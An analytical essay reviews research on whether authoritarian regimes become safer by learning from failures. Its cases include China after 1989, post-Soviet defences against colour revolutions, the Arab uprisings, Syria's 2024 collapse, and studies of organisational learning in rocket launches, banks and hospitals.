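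Learning makes a regime steadily safer only if later lessons add to earlier ones. Every Chinese leader since 1989 has accepted two lessons, that the party must keep its monopoly on power and that it must deliver economic growth. But the warnings about dogmatism and concentrated power disappeared from the official account, although nobody had shown them to be wrong. If they were right, the party has become less safe in that respect since 2004.

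The lesson the party draws from the Soviet collapse has kept changing. In January 2021 Xi told a seminar that the Soviet party fell because it had cut itself off from the people and become a privileged group that protected its own interests. Later that year he promoted a programme of "common prosperity" to reduce inequality. Neil Thomas, another contributor to the collection by Dimitrov and colleagues, takes this as a shift from ideology back towards institutions. Thomas also writes that Xi wants the party "to live forever", but Xi still has to judge which lessons are right.

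### The colour revolutions, 2011 and 2022

In *Diffusion-Proofing* (2013), Koesel and Bunce found that the Chinese and Russian leaderships responded to the colour revolutions and the Arab uprisings with similar pre-emptive measures, which they call "diffusion-proofing", meant to deter their citizens from joining in. China took these measures even though the colour revolutions posed no obvious threat to it, since they began with disputed elections and China holds no national elections. Most of the Arab uprisings, by contrast, had little to do with elections. In *Guardians of the Status Quo* (2018), Koesel extended the comparison to Azerbaijan and Saudi Arabia and again found similar methods.

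That finding may mean that the leaders drew one general lesson, that protest spreads across borders and a government should act before it arrives. Or they may have had a standard set of controls and used it whenever they felt nervous. If they had studied each wave closely, their responses to such different events should have differed more. Similarly, the party's tighter rules for foreign civic groups fit its fear of colour revolutions, but the new law took effect in 2017, more than a decade after the uprisings in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan. About 7,000 such groups worked in China before the law, and 605 had kept their registration by 2022, most of them in uncontroversial fields such as trade and education.

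The response in 2011 was quicker and more specific. In February, anonymous posts online called on Chinese citizens to hold a "Jasmine revolution" like Tunisia's. The authorities blocked searches for words such as "Egypt", "Cairo" and "Jasmine", and soon set up a State Internet Information Office, Fair Observer reported. Two internal publications from 2013 that Dimitrov cites discuss how mobile phones had helped protesters to organise in the Arab Spring and in Russia. Police came to see that the same phones let them detect protests that were still being planned. The policy closely matches the lesson, but its results are harder to judge. Few people answered the calls of 2011, but the economy was growing fast and the posts had no organised movement behind them, so the calls would probably have failed anyway.

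The blank-placard protests of November 2022 came after nearly three years of lockdowns and reached dozens of cities. The government gave way on covid restrictions, but police detained the best-known organisers. Lu Shaye, then China's ambassador to France, said that white is also a colour and blamed hostile foreign forces for trying to start a colour revolution.

Leaders who think the lockdowns caused the protests will drop an unpopular policy sooner next time, while leaders who believe in a foreign plot will tighten their controls. Lu's remarks do not show which view prevailed in Beijing, since an official has good reason to blame foreigners in public even if he knows they were not responsible. The protests broke out while surveillance was at its most intrusive, which suggests to Dimitrov that surveillance cannot replace responding to complaints.

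### Has the party become safer?

The Chinese Communist Party had ruled for 77 years by 2026, three more than its Soviet counterpart. Dimitrov attributes much of this longevity to learning, and thinks China might no longer be a communist state without it. Hart also expects the party to avoid a Soviet-style collapse, partly because it is obsessed with that example and watches for any repetition.

Even if the Chinese Communist Party avoids a Soviet-style collapse, Hart thinks it will eventually lose power in some other way, because regimes often fall through surprise and compounded errors, and because a party of nearly 100 million members contains far more disagreement than is visible. The Soviet party also seemed solid, but by 1991 it had collapsed, within seven years of Gorbachev taking power.

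Dimitrov is himself pessimistic about the policies that he credits with the party's survival. He thinks each of them is reaching its limit:

- A crackdown on technology companies in 2020 and 2021 wiped 1.5 trillion dollars off their market value. In one sample of 124 tycoons, a fifth had faced conviction, detention or corruption allegations between 2008 and 2017.
- Citizens now bring fewer complaints to the official petition offices, where the number peaked at 13.7 million in 2004, and have turned to protest instead.
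- Officials have banned popular Chinese pop idols for looking effeminate, though the point of promoting Chinese entertainment was to keep people from looking for the foreign kind.
- Party members are getting older. The share aged 61 or over rose from 11.5% in 1989 to 28.1% in 2021.

Dimitrov sees more repression in place of these policies. He and a co-author analysed more than 65,000 protests over wages, land and similar grievances between late 2013 and mid-2016. The authorities made concessions in fewer than 1% of the 2,604 that were large or disruptive. Earlier research had found the authorities much more willing to make concessions. Dimitrov regards rising repression as a sign of weakness, because long-lived autocracies have usually used it selectively. Repression also discourages people from telling officials what is wrong.

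Dimitrov's evidence of decline is mixed. Applications to join the party fell from 2016, but the party had just cut the number of places, and applications recovered somewhat between 2021 and 2023. Many scholars wrongly expected China to collapse in the 1990s, and Dimitrov notes that the country has surprised them.

In 2008 Shambaugh concluded that the party was resilient and would keep its grip on power, but by 2015 he predicted its protracted decline. In a 2015 talk reported in Dunleavy's *China Expert* (2015), he said that the party had recognised 25 factors behind the Soviet collapse. By his estimate, about half were present in China when he wrote his book, and about three-quarters were by 2015. These proportions are impressions, not measurements, and the party is still in power more than a decade after his prediction. But if he was even roughly right, more of the warning signs appeared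 in China even though the party knew what they were.

A further objection is that the party may not be able to keep learning. Daniel Koss, in his chapter for Chiu and colleagues, credits the party with an exceptional record of adaptation, much of it achieved by reviving old methods. It first imported party cells, its small local branches, to launch a revolution, and it now uses them to influence private firms. Koss argues that this works because party organisers know from history what cells do well and badly. In a 1981 resolution, the Central Committee blamed Mao and other leaders for the disasters of his rule and warned against concentrating power in one person. The 2021 resolution for the party's centenary passed over the famine of the Great Leap Forward, which killed tens of millions, and the violence of the Cultural Revolution.

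Koss finds the same change in local archives. Until recently, two history offices in Hebei province compiled detailed and fairly candid records, some from classified files. Since 2017, party inspectors have spent two months in each. They gave one office a list of 41 tasks, including monthly study of Xi's latest statements and closer adherence to his principles for writing history. The party wants a glorious past to justify its rule, so it has to give up some of the record it would need to learn from its mistakes.

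Koss shows that the histories officials learn from have got worse. He does not show that this has yet led to a particular bad decision, and the top leaders may have better sources than local officials. But future top leaders will come from today's local officials, many of whom will have learned a flattering version of history.

The hardest problem in judging whether this learning mattered is the lack of a comparison case, a China that went through 1989 without learning from it. China's regime may have survived because it was already sturdier than those that fell. ChinaFile's *The Anatomy of Collapse* argues this, noting that Chinese communists won power in their own war, whereas Soviet forces imposed most of the Eastern European regimes. The Soviet and Yugoslav regimes were also home-grown and still fell, so this cannot be the whole explanation. China was also less exposed to foreign ideas.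 American media reached at most 6.2% of Chinese adults, in 2018, while more than half the adults in several Eastern European countries had listened to Western radio during the Cold War. Chinese policy caused part of that difference, but part of it existed before 1989.

The other four surviving communist regimes are the closest thing to a comparison group for China. Together, the five have ruled for about 175 years since 1991 without a collapse. If each had faced a constant 2% risk of collapse per year, independently of the others, the chance of all five surviving would be only 3%, so their risk has probably been lower than that. With a constant 1% risk, the chance is 17%, so their survival can be explained without assuming that the risk fell over time. The five also include North Korea, which Dimitrov cites as a regime that may have survived on repression and ideology alone, without the changes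 he describes in China.

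## Learning from the colour revolutions and the Arab uprisings

Rulers in the former Soviet Union and the Arab world had less time than the Chinese Communist Party to study foreign collapses, and more reason to hurry, because opponents at home were already copying methods that had just worked in neighbouring countries. Their reactions are the main evidence outside China for vicarious learning, which is learning from other regimes' crises instead of one's own. Several governments clearly learned in this way, but it is much less clear that doing so kept them in power. The Syrian regime, for years a standard example of such learning, collapsed in December 2024.

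### Blocking the steps of an electoral revolution

In October 2000 protesters in Serbia overthrew Slobodan Milošević after a disputed presidential election, and opposition movements in Georgia and Ukraine later borrowed much of their method. In its fullest form, the opposition first united behind one challenger. Exit polls and observers then showed that the government had falsified the count, independent media spread the news, and crowds held the capital until part of the police and the elite changed sides.

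Alyaksandr Lukashenka, the president of Belarus, had exchanged regular visits with Milošević, and the crowds in Belgrade had shouted that Lukashenka would be next. He faced an election in September 2001. *Preempting Democracy* (Silitski, 2005) describes how the Belarusian opposition imitated the Serbian one, even choosing a bland centrist as its joint candidate, while the government prepared for the same strategy. The government banned exit polls as unscientific and refused accreditation to more than 2,000 observers days before the vote. Officials counted the ballots with their backs to the remaining observers. The government shut down the mobile network and blocked access to opposition websites from the close of polls until Lukashenka declared victory. The protests drew a few thousand people and ended within two days.

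More measures followed in 2003 and 2004, and again after Ukraine's Orange Revolution that winter. Russia adopted many similar ones. The table lists the main measures and the step each would obstruct, as reported by Silitski and in Finkel and Brudny's *No more colour! Authoritarian regimes and colour revolutions in Eurasia* (2012).

| Step in the opposition's method | Belarus | Russia |
|---|---|---|
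| Unite behind a strong challenger | Jailed a likely candidate for 2006 | Changed election rules to shut out parties the Kremlin did not control |
| Show that the count was false | Banned exit polls and turned observers away | Almost eliminated independent election monitoring |
| Tell the public | Cut phones and websites on election night | Silenced independent television channels |
| Organise volunteers | Closed nearly 100 civic groups | Moved to ban foreign funding and sponsored its own youth movement, Nashi |
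| Hold the streets | Fined protesters up to a year's income and trained police to stop rallies as they began | Staged mass rallies in its own support |

Finkel and Brudny call this kind of response the "mirror image" of the activists' methods. Nashi is the most literal example, since youth movements had led the protests in Serbia and Ukraine. Belarus also guarded against defections. Lukashenka fired the head of the security service for meeting protesters after a referendum in 2004. Lukashenka's new chief of staff said he aimed to avoid situations like those "south of the border", meaning in Ukraine.

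Some of the measures in the table did not come from foreign lessons. In 1996 Lukashenka introduced early voting, which observers could not watch, and in 1999 several of his leading opponents died or disappeared, all before Milošević fell. The Kremlin moved against critical television channels well before Georgia's revolution. Silitski himself writes that the Orange Revolution vindicated a policy Lukashenka had followed for a decade. The measures of 2001 are better evidence of learning because they targeted particular techniques that had just succeeded in Serbia.

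It is unclear whether they saved the regime. Polls taken a few weeks later suggested that Lukashenka would have won a clean vote in 2001 with about 56%, instead of the official 75%. But fraud may well have decided the referendum of October 2004, which let him run for a third term. The official result was 79% in favour, while a Gallup exit poll put support at no more than 49%. The opposition had proof of fraud but could not get it to the public. No more than 5,000 people protested on the day, and in a later survey 48% of respondents thought the vote had been free and fair.

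Silitski concluded that repression had made a Ukrainian-style revolution in Belarus almost impossible, as long as people believed that Lukashenka would win any ballot. The countermeasures worked for well over a decade, but by August 2020 many people had stopped believing this. After another implausible official landslide, crowds of 100,000 or more marched in Minsk, and the regime survived through mass arrests, torture and Russian support.

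### From Minsk to Moscow

Although Russia is much more powerful than Belarus, it learned from its neighbour. According to Hall, many of the Kremlin's first measures against colour revolutions came from direct dialogue with the Belarusian authorities. Silitski's *Contagion Deterred* describes this cooperation as part of an emerging "authoritarian international". The borrowing seems to have continued. During the Moscow protests of 2011–12, the Kremlin used methods that Belarus had tried on its own protesters in 2010. After the uprising in Kyiv in the winter of 2013–14, it merged loyal groups into a single "anti-Maidan" movement, named after the square where the Ukrainian protesters had gathered.

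Officials can learn from such talks why a measure worked, which they would not learn by copying it. However, much of what is known about these talks comes from anonymous interviews.

Opponents of a successful revolution may also learn more from it than its supporters do, at least for a time. Eurozine's *Revolution and anti-revolution in the post-Soviet space*, an essay by a Belarusian social scientist, argues that revolutionary movements stagnate intellectually once they take power, while the circles around threatened and defeated regimes go through an intellectual revival.

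### Six regimes that survived

Finkel and Brudny introduce a set of studies of Russia, Belarus, Azerbaijan, Uzbekistan, Tajikistan and Iran. They sort these governments' reactions into five strategies: isolating the country from foreign influence, marginalising the opposition, distributing benefits to supporters, repression, and persuading citizens that Western-style democracy is foreign or harmful. The six countries differ greatly in wealth, institutions and strength, yet all their governments drew on these strategies. Finkel and Brudny's explanation is that all six were studying the same opponent. Activists could reuse the methods of the colour revolutions from one country to the next, so the governments' defences became similar too.

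The mix varied by country. Russia relied mostly on persuasion and used little repression, Iran relied heavily on repression and isolation, and Uzbekistan combined moderate repression with generous benefits and the co-optation of local institutions. In Azerbaijan, the ruling Aliev family worried less about the rural poor than about rich insiders who might defect, and concentrated on keeping the elite together. On this account, each government's choice depended on how serious it judged the threat to be and how strong it believed the regime was compared with its opposition.

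The political scientist Lucan Way explains their survival differently. He argues that an autocrat is safe with any one of three assets: a well-organised ruling party held together by more than material rewards, a large and cohesive security apparatus, or discretionary control of the economy. In his account, countermeasures matter little if a regime has one of these and will not save it if it has none. Finkel and Brudny reply that the governments they studied put much of their effort into other things, such as ideology, and that rulers themselves choose to build parties and police forces.

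That reply is better evidence of what rulers did than of why they survived. Tajikistan scored low on all five strategies because the state was too weak and divided to do much, yet it had no colour revolution. People there remembered that mass mobilisation had led to a civil war in the 1990s, and many wanted no more of it. The government was therefore about as safe, for the time being, as neighbouring governments that had learned more. The link between learning and safety also looks weak in Iran, where the government studied the colour revolutions intently but still faced mass protests over a disputed election in 2009.

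Finkel and Brudny rightly criticise earlier research for looking mainly at countries where revolutions succeeded. But the governments in all six of their own cases survived, so the comparison cannot show whether governments that learned fell less often than those that did not. Ukraine under Viktor Yanukovych would have been a useful seventh case, because he often asked his advisers what Russia had done in a similar situation and was still overthrown in 2014.

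### The Arab uprisings

The post-Soviet governments had a year or more between most of the revolutions they watched, but the Arab governments had only weeks. Tunisia's president fled on 14 January 2011, Egypt's resigned on 11 February, and by mid-March there were protests or open revolts in Libya, Yemen, Bahrain and Syria.

Heydemann and Leenders (2011), in *Authoritarian Learning and Authoritarian Resilience*, argue that protesters and rulers were learning at the same time. Protesters copied slogans and tactics from one country to the next, which gave them an early advantage. Rulers then adapted to those tactics, watched how foreign powers were reacting, and gained the advantage. Rulers who faced protests late in the sequence had the most examples to learn from. Several came to believe that their best option was to repress the protests and outlast them.

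The order of events fits the idea that rulers learned from earlier uprisings, since the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt fell within weeks and no later ruler fell so quickly. But later rulers also had different armies, oil revenues and foreign allies, and later protesters had begun to see what could go wrong. Lynch (2016), in *How Arab Authoritarian Regimes Learned to Defeat Popular Protests*, notes that pictures of Syria's civil war discouraged people elsewhere from protesting. That made other regimes safer whether or not their rulers had learned anything.

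Leenders, in the POMEPS collection, proposes the term "counter-revolutionary bricolage" for the way Arab rulers assembled their policies from whatever was to hand. On this view, a threatened government takes a technique from one country, equipment from another and advice from a third, then adapts them for local use. Iran helped the Syrian government counter protests and police the internet, and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah gave it tactical advice and training. Gulf governments hired private security companies and retired Western officers. Western firms sold "lawful interception" software to most Arab regimes, which used it to spy on their citizens. Leenders thinks these governments may have learned as much from their ties to democracies as from their ties to fellow autocrats, though much of this is a proposal for research.

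The four regimes that Bank and Edel compare met protests after Tunisia and Egypt had already shown what could happen, yet they chose very different combinations of repression, material benefits and legal reform. The best-known measures of 2011 give an idea of the range:

| Regime | Repression | Material benefits | Legal reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | Police blocked marches in the capital | Tax cuts on sugar and cooking oil, large public pay rises | Ended a 19-year state of emergency |
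| Bahrain | Troops cleared the main protest camp under emergency law | A grant of 1,000 dinars per family | Set up an independent inquiry into the crackdown |
| Jordan | Comparatively little force | Higher subsidies and public pay | Amended the constitution |
| Syria | Army sieges of rebellious towns | A public-sector pay rise | Ended a 48-year state of emergency, then shot protesters the next day |

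The four regimes' policies differed more than one would expect if all had drawn the same lesson from Tunisia and Egypt. Bank and Edel find that regimes learned mainly from nearby, politically similar countries. In the POMEPS collection, Bank and Thomas Richter point out that Jordan's constitutional reform followed the design and even the steps of Morocco's. Both countries are monarchies, and Morocco's king had calmed protests that summer by offering changes that left most of his power intact. The Syrian government paid close attention to Libya, where Muammar Gaddafi was losing a civil war, and tried to avoid what it thought were his mistakes.

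This is in slight tension with Leenders's picture of governments collecting techniques from all over the world. Both may be true if rulers buy tools wherever they can but decide whether to use them, and how far to go, by looking at what happened to rulers like themselves. Either way, rulers learn less from a collapse than one might suppose if those who see themselves as different ignore it.

Algeria is another case in which a regime's survival is easily mistaken for skill. In the same collection, Merouan Mekouar argues that local protests became national uprisings in Egypt and Libya when respected figures or groups unexpectedly joined them, which others took as a sign that something unusual was happening. In Algeria and Morocco only marginal groups took part early on, and the protests faded. The subsidies and the end of the state of emergency may have helped, but if Mekouar is right, the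 Algerian government was also partly lucky in who joined the protests.

Bank and Edel cite Bahrain as an example of a constrained regime. On 13 March 2011, the crown prince publicly offered the opposition talks on political reform. The next day a Saudi-led force crossed the causeway into the country, and on 15 March the king declared a state of emergency. The regime survived, but a divided ruling family and a powerful neighbour that feared reform left it little room to act on a conciliatory lesson, even if some in the palace had drawn one.

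### Evidence from many countries

Case studies tend to cover governments that reacted visibly. Statistical studies can also include governments that did not, but they measure policies rather than beliefs.

Danneman and Ritter (2014), in *Contagious Rebellion and Preemptive Repression*, start from the finding that nearby civil wars make people more likely to rebel at home. A government that knows this has a reason to crack down before a rebellion starts. They measured each state's exposure to foreign civil wars, weighted by location, and tested the idea with a Bayesian hierarchical model, which allows for differences between groups of observations. States committed more human rights violations as civil war increased around them, and the result was robust.

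This is evidence that rulers respond to danger abroad, but they may not have learned anything new, since they may already have known that wars spread. Some of the repression may also have been a response to refugees, weapons or fighters that had already brought trouble across the border. The study does not measure whether the crackdowns prevented rebellions, so it provides no direct evidence about the risk of collapse.

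Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster (2017), in *Counterbalancing, spatial dependence, and peer group effects*, come closer to learning. Counterbalancing is a way of guarding against coups in which a ruler divides the armed forces into separate organisations, such as an army and a presidential guard, so that each can check the other. The study uses data from 1976 to 2005 to ask whether a government does more of this when its peers do. In simplified form, a spatial-lag model of this kind is

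y = ρ × (average y among the country's peers) + domestic factors + error

where y is the country's level of counterbalancing and ρ measures how closely it follows its peers. With an invented ρ of 0.2, a rise of one point in the peer average would go with a rise of 0.2 points at home, before any further rounds of mutual influence.

Böhmelt and colleagues tested whether rulers copy precautions from their peers, defining peers either by similar institutions or by a similar history of coups. They found an effect only with the second definition. Rulers seem to copy governments that have been through the same kind of trouble, whether or not their political systems look alike, as one would expect if they were judging whose experience was relevant. This makes the finding the best statistical evidence here for learning as opposed to mere diffusion, the spread of a practice by whatever route. The evidence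 is still indirect, because countries with many past coups may share other features that lead them separately to the same precaution.

Miller, Joseph and Ohl (2018), in *Are coups really contagious?*, question earlier findings that coups spread from country to country. The methods behind those findings could not distinguish real diffusion from coup-prone countries happening to be neighbours, or from one shock, such as an economic crisis, hitting many of them at once. They also doubt that coups should spread the way protests do, because a crowd abroad can inspire a crowd at home, whereas a handful of officers depends much more on local opportunities.

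If they are right, some rulers have been defending themselves against a danger that did not exist. Research by Jonathan Powell and Curtis Bell, which Lynch cites, finds that threatened leaders often increase repression after a coup elsewhere. These leaders would have reacted to a foreign event, and perhaps drawn a lesson from it, without becoming any safer.

Laws restricting non-governmental organisations have spread too. After Russia passed its foreign agents law in 2012, Azerbaijan passed restrictions in 2013, Tajikistan in 2014, Kazakhstan in 2016, and Ukraine and China in 2017. These governments may have been following Russia's example, but a shared fear of foreign funding could equally explain the sequence. Ukraine had overthrown its president three years earlier and was at war with Russian-backed forces, so it had its own reasons. Maria Josua compared how Arab regimes reacted to the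 uprisings and found no systematic sign that their responses spread in waves, as the protests had.

None of this research treats regime collapse as the outcome to explain. It supports the claim that rulers watch each other and often act on what they see, but whether those actions lower the risk of collapse has to be inferred from cases like Syria.

### Syria, 2011 to 2024

Researchers on authoritarian learning knew Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria better than any other. In 2009, two years before the uprising, Heydemann and Leenders began a project comparing it with Iran, and their policy paper *Resilient Authoritarianism in the Middle East* (2011) drew lessons from the two countries. Assad stayed in office for more than thirteen years after protests broke out in March 2011, although many people had expected him to be forced out like the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt.

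The Syrian government changed how it worked. Heydemann found that it could force new practices on its security services, whether or not their members agreed, because it punished anyone who resisted. When a local official in the eastern city of Deir al-Zour objected to the brutality of new orders, his superiors silenced the criticism. In 2012, according to a military analyst whom Heydemann quotes, the air force made officers sign an order to bomb civilians in rebel areas. Pilots who refused disappeared, and some never came back.

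The government was less successful at adapting its economic policy. Rules against exporting capital failed to stop money from leaving, and subsidy cuts set off protests in government-held areas. Armed groups and businessmen on the government's side grew more independent of it. Heydemann concludes that how well a regime learns may vary more between its own departments than between regimes. By 2016, then, the literature already described a government that could adapt its use of violence quickly but little else.

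Assad's government also had military help from abroad that few governments get. Hezbollah fighters and Iranian-organised militias held the front lines, and Russia's air force joined the war in September 2015. Leenders found little sign that Russian advice shaped Syrian methods. Russian officers reportedly wanted Assad to dissolve the National Defence Forces, a large militia in which Iran had invested heavily, and rely on the regular army, but he kept the militia. He retook eastern Aleppo in 2016 with his allies' support, and held about two-thirds of the country by the time Russia and Turkey agreed a ceasefire in the north-west in 2020.

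On 27 November 2024 a coalition led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked from that north-western pocket. Within three days it had taken most of Aleppo. Hama fell on 5 December and Homs two days later. In the early hours of 8 December Assad fled to Moscow while the rebels entered Damascus almost unopposed. In twelve days the offensive had removed both the ruling group and its rules. The Baath Party had ruled since 1963 and the Assad family since 1970.

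Assad's allies had changed most. Russia had been fighting in Ukraine since 2022 and could spare little for Syria. Israel had killed Hezbollah's leader and many of its commanders in the autumn of 2024, and had been bombing Iranian targets in Syria for years. So the forces that had rescued Assad were weak or occupied elsewhere at the same time, for reasons that had little to do with him.

The army was too weak to replace them. Many of its soldiers were conscripts who earned the equivalent of a few tens of dollars a month, and the pound had fallen from about 50 to the dollar before the war to more than 10,000. On 4 December, after losing Aleppo, Assad decreed a 50% pay rise for career soldiers, but units kept leaving their posts. Each soldier faced much the same problem as a citizen deciding whether to join a revolt, because fighting on made sense only if enough others would fight too. Fear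 of punishment had kept pilots flying in 2012, when the state looked likely to survive. Once it no longer did, the threat of punishment stopped working across the whole army at the same time.

Between 2011 and 2016, Assad's government learned how to survive an uprising with the help of powerful allies, but not how to survive without them or how to keep an underpaid army loyal in a ruined economy. Its success may even have hidden the need to learn either. After 2020 the front barely moved, and in 2023 the Arab League readmitted Syria. Assad turned down Turkish offers of talks that might have reduced the danger from the north, which was reasonable if the war was over.

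Although Assad's government eventually collapsed, its learning was probably real. That learning suited one kind of threat, but the methods it produced made another kind worse. Bombing and besieging its own cities helped the regime outlast the uprising, but also wrecked the economy that had to pay its soldiers and left it dependent on foreign forces it could not command. A sceptic could argue that the regime learned little itself, and that earlier scholars gave it credit that belonged to Iran, Hezbollah and Russia. The timing supports this, since the regime lasted as long as its protectors could fight for it. But allies do not explain why the security services held together through 2011 and 2012, before the heaviest foreign intervention, when many other armies might have split.

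The order of these events matters more than the final result in judging the claim that learning makes regimes steadily safer. An observer in 2021 would have seen a Syrian regime that had survived a near-fatal crisis, adapted, and faced less visible danger each year. The risk of collapse may well have fallen after 2016. By late 2024 it was higher than at any time in the previous decade, although the government still knew all the techniques that had saved it.

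## Whether lessons from failures and near-misses are sound and last

Learning can make a regime steadily safer only if its lessons are mostly true and it retains them until they are needed. Regimes collapse too rarely for anyone to check this by counting collapses. The best evidence comes from organisations that fail more often and keep records of their failures, such as rocket programmes, banks and hospitals.

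### Rockets

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, studied organisations that launch satellites and spacecraft into orbit. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, their sample covers more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. They used logistic regression, which estimates how factors change the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, to test whether an organisation's record predicts the result of its next launch. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail afterwards than those with no failures on record, and they learned more from failures than from successes.

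The model also estimates that after a year, organisations still had 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. If the 89% rate applied to regimes and held year after year, a regime that hopes to rule for centuries would keep about 31% of a lesson after ten years and about 10% after twenty.

In 2002 the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation during launch. The mission succeeded, and NASA barely investigated. Early the next year a similar loss of foam destroyed Columbia and killed its crew of seven. Investigators then reviewed 30,000 documents and recommended 29 changes. Madsen and Desai attribute the difference to NASA having counted the Atlantis flight as a success.

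Unlike a rocket programme, which can continue after losing a rocket, a regime does not survive its own collapse. It can therefore learn first-hand only from near-misses, and can learn from outright failures only by watching other regimes.

### Banks

Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, asked whether US commercial banks became more likely to survive after other banks, or savings institutions, had failed or nearly failed. Local events helped them more than distant ones, and other banks' near-failures helped more than their failures. Near-failures may have helped more because banks could also learn from them what had worked in a recovery.

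*Organizational Learning from Extreme Performance Experience* (Kim, Kim and Miner, 2009) estimates the size of such effects from about 63,000 quarterly observations of 2,696 US banks founded between 1984 and 1998, of which 259 failed. Each additional recent recovery by another bank in the same state was associated with a hazard of failure about 1.3% lower, and each additional recent failure with one about 0.4% higher. A bank could have dozens of recoveries to learn from, so the combined effect was large. Some of it may reflect local economic conditions, since more banks recover and fewer fail when the economy is strong.

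Kim and colleagues mainly studied the effect of a bank's own near-failures, which they defined as periods when its financial rating, on a scale from 1 to 300, stayed below 125 for at least two quarters and then recovered. Each near-failure added 1 to the bank's experience score at first, and less as it aged. They found that experience raised the risk of failure until the score reached 1.00, after which more experience lowered it. They argue that after one recovery, managers trust whatever they did at the time, even if something else saved the bank, and that further recoveries let them compare cases.

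But near-failures do so much harm that, on the study's estimates, a bank with no record of exceptional success would need a score of about 2 to end up safer than a bank that had never had a near-failure. The highest score in the sample was 1.41. Near-failures also tend to happen to weak banks. Kim and colleagues allowed for each bank's current rating, size and local economy, but they did not observe what managers learned, so they cannot fully separate bad lessons from bad management.

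Kim and colleagues also interviewed bankers. A manager on the West Coast conceded that the property market looked risky but expected no serious crisis even if it crashed, because "many of us paid our dues" in the crash of the early 1990s. The researchers treat the remark as a sign of useful experience. It could equally be overconfidence, since the manager was speaking about fifteen years after that crash, around the time of a much larger one.

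### Treating a near-miss as a success

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested how people react to events in which chance helped avert a failure. In their first study, participants rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near-miss or a failure. They rated the near-miss manager about the same as the successful one, and clearly distinguished both from the manager who failed. The participants included NASA employees and contractors as well as students.

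In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley had participants run a simulated vehicle day by day, with payoffs at stake and estimates of wheel damage to consult. Everyone saw data on past failures, but one group also read about near-misses. The near-miss information led people to choose the riskier option.

Feeling safer after a near-miss is sometimes reasonable. In Angeletos and colleagues' model of regime change, surviving a large attack shows that a regime is stronger than some citizens had thought. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether their participants reasoned this way and concluded that many felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure.

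Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people underestimate later dangers when they see a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur, and that seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracts this. The Chinese Communist Party had good reason to see 1989 as a disaster that almost happened, because ten other communist regimes fell by the end of 1991. After the 2020 ceasefire, Assad behaved more as if he had avoided disaster and could relax.

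### A test that finds learning in random numbers

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) starts from a contradiction in the evidence: statistical studies mostly find that organisations learn from failure, while researchers who work inside organisations find that such learning is rare. Executives told one of these researchers, Amy Edmondson, that perhaps 2% to 5% of their organisations' failures deserved blame, but that people treated 70% to 90% as if they did. As a result, many failures go unreported.

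In simplified form, the standard statistical test is

chance of failure now = α + β₁ × (past successes) + β₂ × (past failures) + error

β₂ tends to be negative even when nobody learns. Researchers nonetheless take a negative β₂ as a sign of learning, because it means that each past failure makes another less likely.

Suppose a programme's launches fail at random, one time in a hundred. The count of past successes climbs until the first failure, while the count of past failures stays at zero. The same pattern then repeats with the failure count at one, and so on. Within each stretch, the failure comes when the success count is highest, so β₁, the coefficient on past successes, comes out positive, as if successes caused failure. But the failure rate has not risen over the whole record, and a negative β₂, the coefficient on past failures, cancels the false rise.

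Running totals also make the usual test of statistical significance unreliable, because chance effects build up in them. The test should give a significant result in 5% of random data sets, but with running totals it does so in about half.

Bennett and Snyder applied the standard test for learning from failure to US liver transplants, counting a death within a day as a failure. In the real records, a hospital's past deaths seemed to make further deaths less likely. When they replaced the real outcomes with random ones, the apparent learning was about twice as strong.

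They then tried a test that uses only the results of the most recent operations. It detects learning in simulated data that contain it, but not in random data. Across more than 111,000 real transplants, the risk that a patient would die within a day was 0.74 percentage points higher if the previous patient had died within a day, compared with a usual risk of about 1.1%. That estimate is imprecise, and deaths further back had no clear effect in either direction.

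*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists Madsen and Desai's paper among those that used similar tests, but does not reanalyse its data, and the extra variables in such papers may reduce the problem. The rocket result may therefore be real, but its size and the 89% figure are in doubt. The corrected test has a weakness too, since it would miss a lesson that takes a year to work out and apply, such as a redesigned engine. The study of banks' own near-failures avoids the main flaw, because a bank fails only once and cannot build up a count of its own failures. Organisations can probably learn from failure, but not automatically, even when they have many failures to learn from.

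### Why regimes are a harder case

About one launch in eleven failed in Madsen and Desai's sample, but a regime may face a serious crisis only once in a decade or a generation. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) reviews two ways of coping with so little history. An organisation can study the one event in greater depth, as the Chinese Communist Party did with the Soviet collapse, or it can simulate experience, for instance by working through what might have happened.

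Neither method guarantees a correct answer. March and colleagues add that organisations have to balance agreeing on an interpretation against finding the right one. In a ruling party that treats the leader's view as binding, agreeing on an interpretation is much easier than finding the right one.

Rulers may also credit the wrong measure for their survival, because each crisis has several plausible explanations. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, call it "superstitious learning" when people feel sure they have learned something but have misjudged how their actions affected the outcome. This happens easily when the outcome hardly depends on what they do. In very good times, for example, almost any policy seems to work, so the organisation becomes attached to whatever it was doing. China's censorship of the 2011 calls for a "Jasmine revolution" may be another example, since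 the calls would probably have failed anyway.

Leaders also tend to credit their own actions for successes and blame other people or outside forces for failures. An autocrat can make everyone else repeat this version of events.

A regime that studies other regimes has more cases to learn from, but fewer than it seems. Levitt and March warn that organisations overestimate how much experience supports a lesson taken from others, and that part of what they learn this way repeats what they already knew. If Russia adopts a method from Belarus, and Belarus takes this as proof that the method works, the two governments still have evidence from only one case.

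Rare events also distort judgement because they are vivid. *Crafting Counterrevolution* (Weyland 2016) examines the revolutions of 1848, which spread across Europe after an uprising in Paris overthrew King Louis-Philippe. Rebels elsewhere rashly assumed that they could repeat this success, and during the upsurge their rulers assumed so too. In another article on 1848, Weyland compares mental shortcuts with other explanations, namely pressure from a great power, the spread of liberal ideas and rational learning. The pattern of events and eyewitness reports from all sides suggest that mental shortcuts played a crucial part. A ruler who treats one striking overthrow as typical may concede far more, or use far more force, than necessary.

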